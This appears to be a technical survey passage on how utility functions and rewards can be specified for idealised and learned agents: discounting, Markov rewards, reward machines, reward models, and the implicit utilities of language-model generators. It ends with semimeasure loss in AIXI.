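"Infinitely often" has no entry because no rewards based on the history so far can add up to this utility function. The previous section showed that no algorithm's guesses converge to the right answer on every history. The same argument applies to any rule that assigns a number to each finite history, including rules that no algorithm can compute.

A utility function can be a sum of computable rewards and still be inadmissible. The previous section's waiting problem and *Jackpot* each give a single computable reward, but the waiting problem has no best policy, and *Jackpot* has an infinite expectation under AIXI's beliefs.

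### What a fixed discount adds

Discounting bounded rewards removes both problems, but it limits how much the later part of a history can matter. Suppose the reward on day t has weight 2⁻ᵗ and lies between 0 and 1. Then, as with Count, two histories that agree for the first ten days differ in utility by at most 2⁻¹⁰, the sum of the remaining weights. This limit excludes *Day eleven*, which is 1 if the lamp lights on day 11 and 0 otherwise, even though a program can compute it by reading eleven days.

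The same bound is also sufficient if it holds for every number of days. Suppose a utility function has values between 0 and 1, and the utilities of any two histories that agree for the first n days differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ. On each day t, the reward adds whatever is needed to raise the total to the lowest utility still possible, up to a maximum of 2⁻ᵗ. The total then never exceeds the lowest utility still possible, and the highest utility still possible never exceeds the total by more than the sum of the remaining weights. That sum shrinks to zero, so the total converges to the utility.

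The restriction is weaker than it looks, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant does not change the agent's choices. The Day eleven utility function satisfies the bound once it is divided by 1,024. A designer can produce this scaled version by giving a reward of 1 every day from day 11 onwards if the lamp lit on day 11, and 0 otherwise.

Rescaling doesn't help if the influence of later days shrinks too slowly. Let *Slow* add 1/t² for each day t on which the lamp lights. *Slow* is computable, but histories that agree for the first 20 days can still differ in utility by about 0.049. With weights of 2⁻ᵗ, daily rewards would have to reach about 51,000 to produce that difference. For histories that agree for the first 40 days, they would have to reach about 27 billion, and no finite limit on rewards is enough for every number of days. Weights of 1/t² would solve the problem.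 More generally, the rule above for setting rewards works for any computable utility function with values between 0 and 1 if the designer may choose weights that shrink slowly enough. But no weights with a finite sum can produce *Ever* or *Never* from bounded rewards, because every such sum is continuous.

Leike and Hutter allow any non-negative weights that have a finite sum and that an algorithm can approximate from below. Some of the resulting utility functions are continuous but not computable. For example, if the reward is always 1, the utility is the sum of the weights, which may be impossible for any algorithm to compute to arbitrary precision.

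### Rewards that depend only on the current state

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a much narrower kind of reward. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest step. This makes planning efficient, because an algorithm can calculate a state's value from the values of the states that may follow it.

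In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test a version of it for Markov rewards with a fixed discount. They consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each kind, they prove that some environment has a goal that no Markov reward can express.

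One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. As an illustration, suppose a lamp is lit on odd days and dark on even days, whatever the agent does. The agent should push only on lit days or only on dark days, but not every day and not never. Under a Markov reward, the value of a policy is one number for what it does on lit days, L, plus another for what it does on dark days, D. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to

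L(push) + D(rest) + L(rest) + D(push).

The values of the two unacceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two acceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. Another of the paper's examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state gives the agent's position but not its earlier moves.

Such failures are not limited to a few special cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a known environment or reports that none exists.

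However, the paper also proves that a goal can have a Markov reward in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function.

These results depend on how "expressing a goal" is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a goal is a single policy that chooses its action from the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They still prefer to define a goal as an ordering of all policies, because learning rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that learning might produce.

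### The axioms behind Markov rewards

Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and they let the discount depend on the step. Four of their axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires the agent to rank any two distributions, possibly as equal, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that mixing each of two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

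The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, compares preferences before and after a step s. If the agent prefers history A to history B by some amount, it must prefer s followed by A to s followed by B by γ(s) times that amount, where γ(s) lies between 0 and 1:

u(sA) − u(sB) = γ(s) [u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, so it does not presuppose utilities. If B is the empty history with utility 0, and r(s) is the utility of s alone, the equation becomes

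u(sA) = r(s) + γ(s) u(A),

which is a Markov reward plus the discounted utility of the rest. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount represent them.

The fifth axiom lets an earlier step weaken or remove a preference, but never reverse it. The alternating lamp example violates this axiom because an agent that pushed on a lit day should rest on the next dark day, while an agent that rested should push. The goal of exactly one registered push fails for a similar reason. The agent prefers a future with one registered push to a future with none, but reverses that preference after a push has registered.

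A Markov reward can represent Ever, even though Ever is neither continuous nor computable. A registered push gives a reward of 1 and sets the discount to 0, while every other step gives a reward of 0 and leaves the discount at 1. Conversely, "exactly one push registers in the first ten days" is easy to compute, but it violates the fifth axiom, so no Markov reward can represent it.

Bowling and colleagues extend preferences to policies that run forever by counting one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the finite histories it produces are always at least as good. This leaves two policies unranked if the advantage keeps switching between them.

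### Risk and several objectives

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 11 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has a higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5. The usual way to represent this preference in expected utility theory is to apply a concave function, such as the square root, to the total reward. The certain option then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

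The best choice now depends on what the agent has already earned. If it starts with 100, the certain option is worth √105 ≈ 10.247, while the gamble is worth 0.5 × √111 + 0.5 × √100 ≈ 10.268, so it should gamble. A Markov reward is the same in both situations if the state doesn't include past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions the same way, their totals differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. So no Markov reward can have a total equal to the square root, logarithm or any other standard risk-averse function of another reward's total. They do not know whether the result also requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, but in practice the factor is usually at least 0.9.

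They also study agents with several reward functions. They prove that if a single Markov reward ranks policies in the same way as some combined objective, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. This rules out many natural ways to combine objectives. Suppose one policy has expected totals of 1 and 0 on two rewards, and another has 0 and 1. A designer who scores each policy by the worse of its two totals gives both policies 0. A policy that flips a coin between them has expected totals of 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Under any weighted sum, the coin-flipping policy scores the average of the other two, so it can't be better than both.

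Constraints on expected totals cause a related problem. Suppose an agent should maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping that of a second at zero or above. Option A has expected totals of (1, 0) and option B has (2, −1), so A is better because B breaks the constraint. Mixing each equally with an option that has (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5) for A and (1, 0) for B. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, and the one with B is better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give another example of such a violation in constrained problems.

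A designer can express more goals with more than one reward function. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies, including the acceptable policies in the alternating lamp example, has a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. Bowling and colleagues note that expressing these extra goals violates at least one of their axioms.

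### Adding memory to the state

Defenders of Markov rewards can reply that when a goal seems to need history, the state is just missing some information. For Exactly once, adding a record of whether zero, one or more pushes have registered is enough. The reward is then 1 for moving from zero to one, −1 for moving from one to more, and 0 otherwise. For the risk-averse agent, the state needs a running total of past rewards, and each new reward is the increase in the square root of that total.

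At the extreme, the state can be the entire history, which makes every reward computed from the history a Markov reward. But then no state ever recurs, and an agent that treats each history as a separate state can't apply what it learned in one to another. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute them. A language model that receives rewards token by token is in a similar position, because its state is all the text so far.

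A reward machine lets rewards depend on past events, but only through a finite set of memory states. It has one rule for moving between these states when certain events occur and another for the reward at each move (*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, 2026). Adding the machine's state to a Markovian environment restores the Markov property, so standard learning algorithms work again. A machine for Exactly once has three memory states, which at most triples the number of states the agent has to learn about. Yang and colleagues prove that discounted reward-machine objectives are PAC-learnable.

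Some rewards can't be computed with finite memory. For example, rewarding the first day on which the numbers of lit and dark days are equal requires a counter with no upper limit. Running totals can also take many values. With daily rewards of 0 or 1, there are n + 1 possible totals after n days if there is no discount, but 2ⁿ if the reward on day t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Ordinary reward machines also can't represent noisy rewards, because they output a fixed number for each transition. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises them to allow noisy rewards.

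*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an overview of ways to represent goals, cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that keep a "stock" alongside the state, which allows goals such as keeping a total within a given range. It also discusses goals written as programs that produce rewards, which can express more than Markov rewards but do not all support efficient planning. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. It finds that reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average rewards can each express a goal that the other two cannot. Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that the less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these broader formalisms is tractable to optimise in general.

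The designer must also know what to add to the state. This is harder when an algorithm learns the reward function from human judgements, because most such algorithms assume a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate warn that this assumption is wrong in many situations. AIXI avoids the problem, since its hypotheses can make each reward depend on the entire history. A rule that needs memory takes a longer program, so it starts with less weight. But Wyeth and Hutter note that without the Markov assumption, it is hard to prove that an agent will perform well.

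More memory cannot help with goals that violate independence, because such goals are not expected utilities of any function on histories. Some attitudes to risk violate independence. For an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance, a larger state does not solve the problem in general, though Bowling and colleagues say that it does in their example. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain 10 ranks above a certain 0. But an equal chance of 10 or 0 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −20 and ranks below a certain 0. Mixing both options equally with a certain 0 has reversed their ranking, which independence rules out.

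Memory is also not enough for goals about what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. A history records only where the agent went. If the environment is known, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward for this goal. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function expresses the goal in every environment, so an agent in an unknown environment would need a reward that depends on its beliefs about what is possible.

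## Values held in a trained sequence model

A designer who can't write down a utility function or a reward rule can train a model to supply the utilities. In an essay on learnt utility functions, Millidge argues that any agent with a complicated goal will need such a model. In an agent like AIXI, a fixed utility function has to rate every future the planner considers. Millidge doubts that anyone could write such a function by hand, even for a goal as simple to state as maximizing paperclips.

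If a handwritten utility function takes the agent's current observations as input, the designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like to its sensors. The agent could also gain utility by staring at paperclips instead of making more. If the function takes the agent's internal picture of the world as input, the designers have to know how the agent will represent paperclips, and the function breaks when learning changes that representation. Board games avoid both problems because their rules define the positions and what counts as a win. A utility function on whole histories of observations avoids the staring problem, since the history still contains paperclips the agent saw earlier, but somebody must still specify which camera images show paperclips. A learned function replaces that specification with examples of states and their utilities. Millidge concedes that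 these problems don't prove a handwritten function is impossible.

One reader replied to Millidge that a fixed planner can still use a learned function, though less efficiently. A planner searches for high scores, so when the function contains errors, the planner tends to find plans that score too highly. Millidge expects the agent's actions to then become incoherent. The reader expects the agent to pursue a strange goal consistently, because optimal decisions are coherent for any utility function. The tests for admissibility support the reader's view, because they apply to the function that training produced, and a function can pass all of them without matching what the designers wanted.

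### Learning scores from comparisons

Developers of language models often train a reward model, which gives a score to a complete response to a prompt. The training data usually consist of comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe the standard assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), the person picks A with probability

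P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))).

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect how well they fit the data. If the responses to one prompt score 2 and 1, and those to another score 0 and −1, scores of 10 and 9 for the second pair would fit equally well. This doesn't matter for a system that answers whatever prompt arrives, but an agent that can influence which prompt comes next would choose between them using a number that the comparisons don't determine.

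If the score is a sum of rewards for single symbols, the comparisons leave more undetermined, because many ways of dividing a total among the symbols fit them equally well. For any function Φ of the text so far, each symbol's reward can be adjusted by adding the change in Φ that the symbol causes. Over a whole response, these changes add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is 0 for every finished text, the adjustment shifts both responses' scores by the same amount, since both start from the same text, and the comparison between them is unchanged.

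The formula fixes the scale of the scores, but that scale reflects how consistently people choose. If they pick A over B every time, a larger difference between their scores always fits the data better. Comparisons between definite responses contain no direct evidence about gambles. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, which gives scores of about 3, 2 and 0. An agent that maximises the expected score will give up a guaranteed B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is above 2/3. The people who made the comparisons may have a different attitude to risk.

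### Utility functions with a bounded context

Most language models today use a neural network design called the transformer, which is also used for reward models. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out that every transformer language model reads a context of at most N symbols. If a reward model scores the first N symbols of a history, its utility function depends on finitely many symbols, so it is computable, continuous and bounded. With ordinary computable beliefs, it passes all the tests for admissibility.

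In practice, no algorithm could check all the inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them.

The agent is also indifferent to everything after the first N symbols. Suppose a model learns *Ever* (1 if a push ever registers) from records that each cover 1,000 days, and cannot process anything later. Its utility function is then "a push registers in the first 1,000 days". If none has registered by then, the agent no longer has a reason to push. For *Count*, which discounts later pushes, the same cut-off changes the utility by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

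A designer could instead have the model score the most recent N symbols every day. If the model gives 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, and the lamp alternates, the scores never converge. A discounted sum of the scores does converge, but the model still has only the last N symbols as input. If it is supposed to reward exactly one push, it can't identify a second push as the second once the first has left its context.

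The bound applies to a single run of the model. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* also considers a procedure that processes longer strings by appending each new symbol to the end. A language model used this way can carry out any computation, so a scoring procedure built on it could take the whole history into account. However, the resulting utility function might not be computable.

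### Values implicit in a generator

Values can also be implicit in a generator, a model that writes text one symbol at a time by giving a probability to each possible next symbol. A developer typically starts from a base model and trains it to write texts with higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base. If q is the generator's distribution over complete strings, training aims to maximise

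E[u(x)] − β KL(q‖base).

The KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/base(x)) over the strings x that the generator writes, and β > 0 sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

q*(x) = base(x) · exp(u(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(q‖q*) for any q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so q* is the unique best choice.

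For example, let the strings be two binary digits long, with utilities u(00) = 0, u(01) = 1, u(10) = 2 and u(11) = 0. Let β = 1 and let the base be uniform, so that it cancels out.

| String | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 01 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

To write these strings from left to right, the generator needs the probability of each next symbol. This is the probability of the prefix with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) also uses this standard step. The weights of the strings that start with 0 add up to 3.72, out of a total of 12.11, so the first symbol is 0 with probability 0.31. The next symbol is 1 with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73 after a 0, and 0 with probability 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 after a 1. The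 probability of the first symbol therefore depends on the utility of every possible continuation.

In reinforcement learning, the soft value of a prefix sums up what could follow it. It is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(u/β) over the base model's continuations. Here it is 0.62 after a 0 and 1.43 after a 1. Both values lie between the average utility of the continuations (0.5 and 1) and the highest (1 and 2). As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the highest utility. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same limit for the equations that define soft values.

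For a fixed β, the generator does not maximise expected utility. In the example, its expected utility is 1.45, compared with 0.75 for the base and 2 for always writing 10. With β = 0.1, it writes 10 more than 99.99% of the time. With a larger β, several fairly good continuations can together be more probable than the best one. If 00 were worth 2, 01 were worth −5, and 10 and 11 were each worth 1.5, the generator with β = 1 would start with a 1 slightly more than half the time, and so miss the best string, 00. It is also not always feasible to search a generator for its most probable string, which *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes can be hard even when every next-symbol probability is easy to compute.

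Rearranging the formula recovers the utility function from the generator:

u(x) = β log(q*(x)/base(x)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every string and doesn't affect choices, but the utilities depend on the base, so a generator alone does not determine a utility function. With a uniform base, the generator in the example has the utilities in the table, up to a constant. If we take the generator itself as the base, the logarithm is 0 for every string and all utilities are equal.

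### What the equivalence results prove

A language model scores each possible next symbol and turns the scores into probabilities with exponentials, as in the formula for q*. Rafailov and colleagues treat the text so far as a state and the next symbol as an action. They prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that for a given base and β these scores correspond one to one to reward functions for single symbols. Every language model is therefore optimal for some reward function, as long as the objective includes the penalty. This is true even of a model with random parameters, so it is not evidence that training has given a model any particular goal.

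Direct Preference Optimization uses this result to train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(q(x)/base(x)). The unknown constant β log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, some generator implies exactly the same choice probabilities with this substitution.

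Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they changed a salary and a job level in a correct summary, and the model's implied rewards singled out the incorrect words. This is suggestive, but they present it as a qualitative observation. In another test, they searched for probable summaries by keeping five candidates at each step instead of one, which raised the model's win rate by 10–15% in comparisons judged by GPT-4. With more than five candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, which is the effect Millidge expects when a planner searches a learned utility function.

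Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, use the chain rule of probability to derive the correspondence between energy-based models and autoregressive generators. An energy-based model scores each whole string and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. They prove that, for strings of bounded length, each energy-based model has exactly one matching generator and each generator has exactly one matching energy-based model, up to the usual constants. To find the generator, one works backwards from the last symbol, adding to each symbol's reward the soft value of the text it leads to.

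For a vocabulary of V symbols and a maximum length of T, recovering the rewards along a string from the generator takes on the order of V × T steps, but computing the generator from the scores takes on the order of Vᵀ. With 50,000 symbols and a length of ten, Vᵀ is about 10⁴⁷. Blondel and colleagues tested the equivalence on models small enough for exact calculation. A generator and an energy-based model trained on the same data converged to the same minimum loss, as the theory predicts.

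The exact result applies when both functions are tables that can hold any numbers. For trained models, there is only a bound on the error: if every next-symbol score is within ε of the correct one, the KL divergence between the generator and the target is at most 2Tε, where T is the number of symbols. For 500 symbols and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 10, which allows large differences. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some transformer achieves any desired ε, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model of practical size exists or that training would find it. They leave open how much harder it is to learn next-symbol scores than scores for whole strings.

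Both papers also assume that the generator writes every symbol, but an agent writes only its actions, and the environment supplies the percepts. Suppose the agent in the two-digit example chooses the first digit and a fair coin determines the second. Applied to whole strings, the formula would give a second digit of 0 a probability of 0.88 after a 1, but the agent can't influence the coin. The correct calculation takes the ordinary average over percepts, which is 0.5 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The agent then writes 0 with probability 0.38 rather than 0.31.

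Over infinite histories, some utility functions have no effect on the generator. Suppose the base chooses "push" or "rest" with equal probability every day and all pushes register. The base then pushes at some point with probability 1, so *Ever* is 1 on all histories except a set of probability zero. This makes exp(u/β) effectively constant, and the generator for *Ever* is identical to the base. So is the generator for *Never*, the opposite goal. If the base gives every finite record positive probability, a bounded continuous utility function can be recovered from the generator up to a constant, because β log(q*/base) converges to the utility plus a constant on every history as the record gets longer.

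### Goals that are easy to score but hard to generate

One method of converting scores into a generator takes Vᵀ steps. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that for some easily scored distributions no feasible method exists. A feasible method here is one that produces a generator whose running time and number of parameters grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Roughly, this means that for some problems an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but no fast algorithm can solve the problem, even with a hint of polynomial size for each input length. The trained parameters correspond to the hint, so the result holds regardless of the data and computing power used in training.

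In this construction, a string consists of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true or false to its variables. The string has positive weight if the assignment makes the formula true, and zero weight otherwise. Scoring a string is easy because it only requires evaluating the formula. But a generator that has just written the formula must compute the probability that the next symbol is 1, meaning that the first variable is true. That probability is positive only if some solution begins with 1.

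Any formula φ can be turned into a new one, "either B is false or φ holds", with the new variable B first. The new formula always has a solution, since B can be false. It has a solution with B true if and only if φ has a solution. One next-symbol probability is therefore enough to determine whether φ can be solved. A fast generator would solve every such problem quickly, which contradicts the assumption.

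A weight of zero corresponds to a utility of −∞, which is not a real number. But Lin and colleagues prove another version in which every string has positive weight, so all utilities can be finite. Even there, no feasible generator can approximate all the next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor.

This result doesn't apply if β is fixed and the utilities stay within a fixed range, say from 0 to R. To choose the next symbol, the generator can draw a complete continuation from the base, accept it with probability exp((u − R)/β), and otherwise draw again. The first symbol of the accepted continuation has exactly the probability q* gives it. On average, this takes at most exp(R/β) draws per symbol, regardless of the length of the text, which is fewer than three when R = β = 1. If sampling from the base and computing u are both fast, the generator is feasible.

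However, such a generator stays close to its base. Suppose one string of 20 binary digits has utility 1 and all others have utility 0. With a uniform base and β = 1, the generator produces the good string about 2.6 times in a million. Producing it half the time requires β ≈ 0.07, at which the method takes up to about a million draws per symbol. Each extra digit doubles the number of draws. The limit matters when good strings are rare under the base and the generator must produce them reliably.

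*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result using only the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. For some fast base model and fast yes-or-no test, no fast generator can write exactly the base model's strings that pass the test. Sometimes the base model causes the difficulty. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that finding the probability that a language model's text ends in the word "love" requires a sum over all texts with that ending, even though checking the last word of a given text is easy.

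Lin and colleagues require the generator to compute probabilities, but the problem remains if it only has to produce samples. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers sentences that state a number and then its two prime factors. A program that writes the sentence as a whole can pick two primes and multiply them. A generator that writes from left to right has to write the product first and then factor it, which is infeasible for large numbers if factoring is hard. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, extend this to all one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. For any such function f, it is hard to write f(x) followed by x from left to right.

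A generator that can insert symbols anywhere avoids this problem by writing x first and then putting f(x) in front of it. Private memory also helps, since the generator can choose x in advance and remember it. Arnon and colleagues show that k bits of memory can reduce the required size of the generator by at most a factor of about 2ᵏ, so a few bits are not enough.

Hidden symbols have a similar effect. In the construction of Lin and colleagues, a generator could write a hidden assignment first and then a visible formula that the assignment satisfies. The hidden symbols must come before the visible text, because they add no power at the end. Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can serve as these hidden symbols. But the probability of the visible text is then a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it, so the utility implied by the generator may be infeasible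 to compute. If somebody else supplies the formula, the generator still has to solve it, even with hidden symbols or insertion.

Another option is to keep the scoring function as a separate model. Lin and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of a pretrained generator by exp(g(x)), where g is a learned score for the whole string. This is the formula for q* with β = 1. On three datasets and with two kinds of neural network, the combination predicted text slightly but significantly better than the generator alone. In their pilot experiments, energy-based models without a pretrained generator did worse than ordinary generators. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) compares the choice between scores and generators to a change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complex step-by-step procedures for producing linguistic forms with simpler descriptions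 of what makes a form good. A search procedure must still find the good strings.

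## Expected utility when some hypotheses stop predicting

Most of the earlier proofs that a best policy exists assume ordinary probabilities, but AIXI's beliefs form a semimeasure, which can leave part of a history's probability unassigned to any next step. Wyeth and Hutter call this part the semimeasure loss. For a semimeasure ν and a finite history x, it is

L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa),

where a ranges over the possible next steps. To calculate an expected utility, we have to decide what utility goes with this missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter compare two answers. Under the death interpretation, the history ends at x, so the agent needs utilities for histories that end. Under the imprecise interpretation, the history continues, but the agent's beliefs leave open how. The two interpretations can rank the same policies differently.

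### Why a universal mixture loses probability

Suppose a program predicts ten days of lamp readings from a fixed list. Before it predicts the eleventh day's, it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and it continues only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether the program will ever make another prediction.

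AIXI can't simply leave out the programs that stop predicting, because no algorithm can list programs that all predict forever and together cover every computable probability distribution. Suppose an algorithm could list such programs ν₁, ν₂, …. We could then compute the mixture that gives weight 2⁻ⁱ to νᵢ. We could also compute a sequence of lamp readings by choosing each day a reading to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.6. After n days, the mixture's probability for the sequence is at most 0.6ⁿ. But the sequence is computable, so some program νₖ on the list predicts it with certainty. The mixture's probability for the sequence can therefore never fall below 2⁻ᵏ, which contradicts the bound of 0.6ⁿ when n is large enough.

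However, an algorithm can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and AIXI's beliefs are a mixture of these. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) examines which levels of computability contain such universal mixtures, and notes that Solomonoff's original one, for predicting sequences without actions, is lower semicomputable. This means an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below, raising the estimates as more programs produce output. The algorithm cannot determine in general whether a program that has not produced its next symbol ever will. If we stop the algorithm after a finite time, the gap between the sum of the estimated probabilities and one is larger still, because some programs that would produce a next symbol have not yet done so.

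### When the history ends

The death interpretation treats L(x) as the probability that the history is x and then stops. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a standard way to turn an incomplete distribution into an ordinary one by adding an outcome that receives the missing probability.

As a small example, take a hypothesis about a single lamp reading. It gives probability 0.4 to a lit lamp and 0.4 to a dark one, and 0.2 is missing. A lit lamp is worth 3 and a dark one 1. If an ended history is worth d, the expected utility is

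0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × d = 1.6 + 0.2d.

The agent's beliefs do not determine d. If the designer sets it to 0, the expected utility is 1.6. If the designer sets it to 5, the agent would rather have the history end than see the lamp light up.

Wyeth and Hutter define their general version of AIXI in this setting. The utility function assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture. A best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which here also involves finite histories. On any infinite history, whether the history ends after n steps or continues must make less and less difference to utility as n grows. Discounted bounded rewards meet this condition if the utility of a history that ends is the sum of the discounted rewards received before the end.

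Without it, the problem of endless waiting returns. This happens, for example, when the agent can end the history whenever it likes, ending it after t days is worth 1 − 1/t, and never ending it is worth 0.

Wyeth doubts that missing probability has much to do with death. Under a universal mixture, histories are most likely to end after records that a short program can describe, such as exactly 1,024 dark days. A few of these points may coincide with the agent's destruction, but many have nothing to do with it. Conversely, AIXI could expect to be destroyed without expecting its history to end. It might predict that its camera images will turn permanently black and that its actions will stop having any effect. Those are ordinary percepts, so the utility function can already assign a value to them.

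### When the beliefs leave the future open

Under the imprecise interpretation, a program that stops producing output has only stopped making predictions. The probability L(x) belongs to the infinite continuations of x, but the beliefs do not determine how to divide it among them. A semimeasure therefore represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. Such a set is called a credal set in imprecise probability theory. In the lamp example, the probability of a lit lamp can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the expected utility anything from 1.8 to 2.2.

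Wyeth and Hutter reduce this range to a single number with the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a set S of infinite histories, let ν(S) be the probability that is certain to lie in S. The probability missing at x counts towards ν(S) only if every continuation of x is in S. For a non-negative utility function u, the Choquet integral is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

With ordinary probabilities, this is a standard formula for the expectation. In the lamp example, the utility is certain to be at least 1, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. For b between 1 and 3 it is 0.4, because only the probability already assigned to a lit lamp counts. For larger b it is 0. The integral is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, the lowest value in the range.

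This holds in general. Let g(x) be the lowest utility among the infinite continuations of x, or the greatest lower bound if there is no lowest. Once x has happened, the agent is guaranteed at least g(x). The probability L(x) missing at x counts towards ν(u ≥ b) exactly when every continuation of x has utility at least b, which means when b ≤ g(x). It therefore contributes L(x) × g(x) to the integral. No allowed distribution gives a lower expected utility than the integral, because it has to move the probability missing at x to continuations of x, which all have utility at least g(x). If u is continuous, every x has a worst continuation, and moving all the probability missing at each x to its worst continuation gives exactly the Choquet integral.

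An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore picks the policy with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. It behaves like an agent that uses the death interpretation and assigns the value g(x) to a history that ends at x. The death interpretation is more general because it also allows an ended history to be worth less than every continuation, or more than the worst one. Wyeth and Hutter note that Choquet integrals can't represent all of these cases.

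The Choquet integral reproduces the usual value of a policy when rewards are never negative and can be 0. In that case, the worst outcome after x is a reward of 0 on every later day, so g(x) is the sum of the discounted rewards received so far. The usual definition assigns the same sum to a history that breaks off after x. Wyeth and Hutter prove the equivalence for a finite set of rewards.

The worst case applies to each portion of missing probability separately, so the agent does not act as if its worst hypothesis were true. If the agent gives weight 0.9 to a hypothesis that predicts forever and 0.1 to one that makes no predictions, the second hypothesis gets the worst possible utility, but with a weight of only 0.1.

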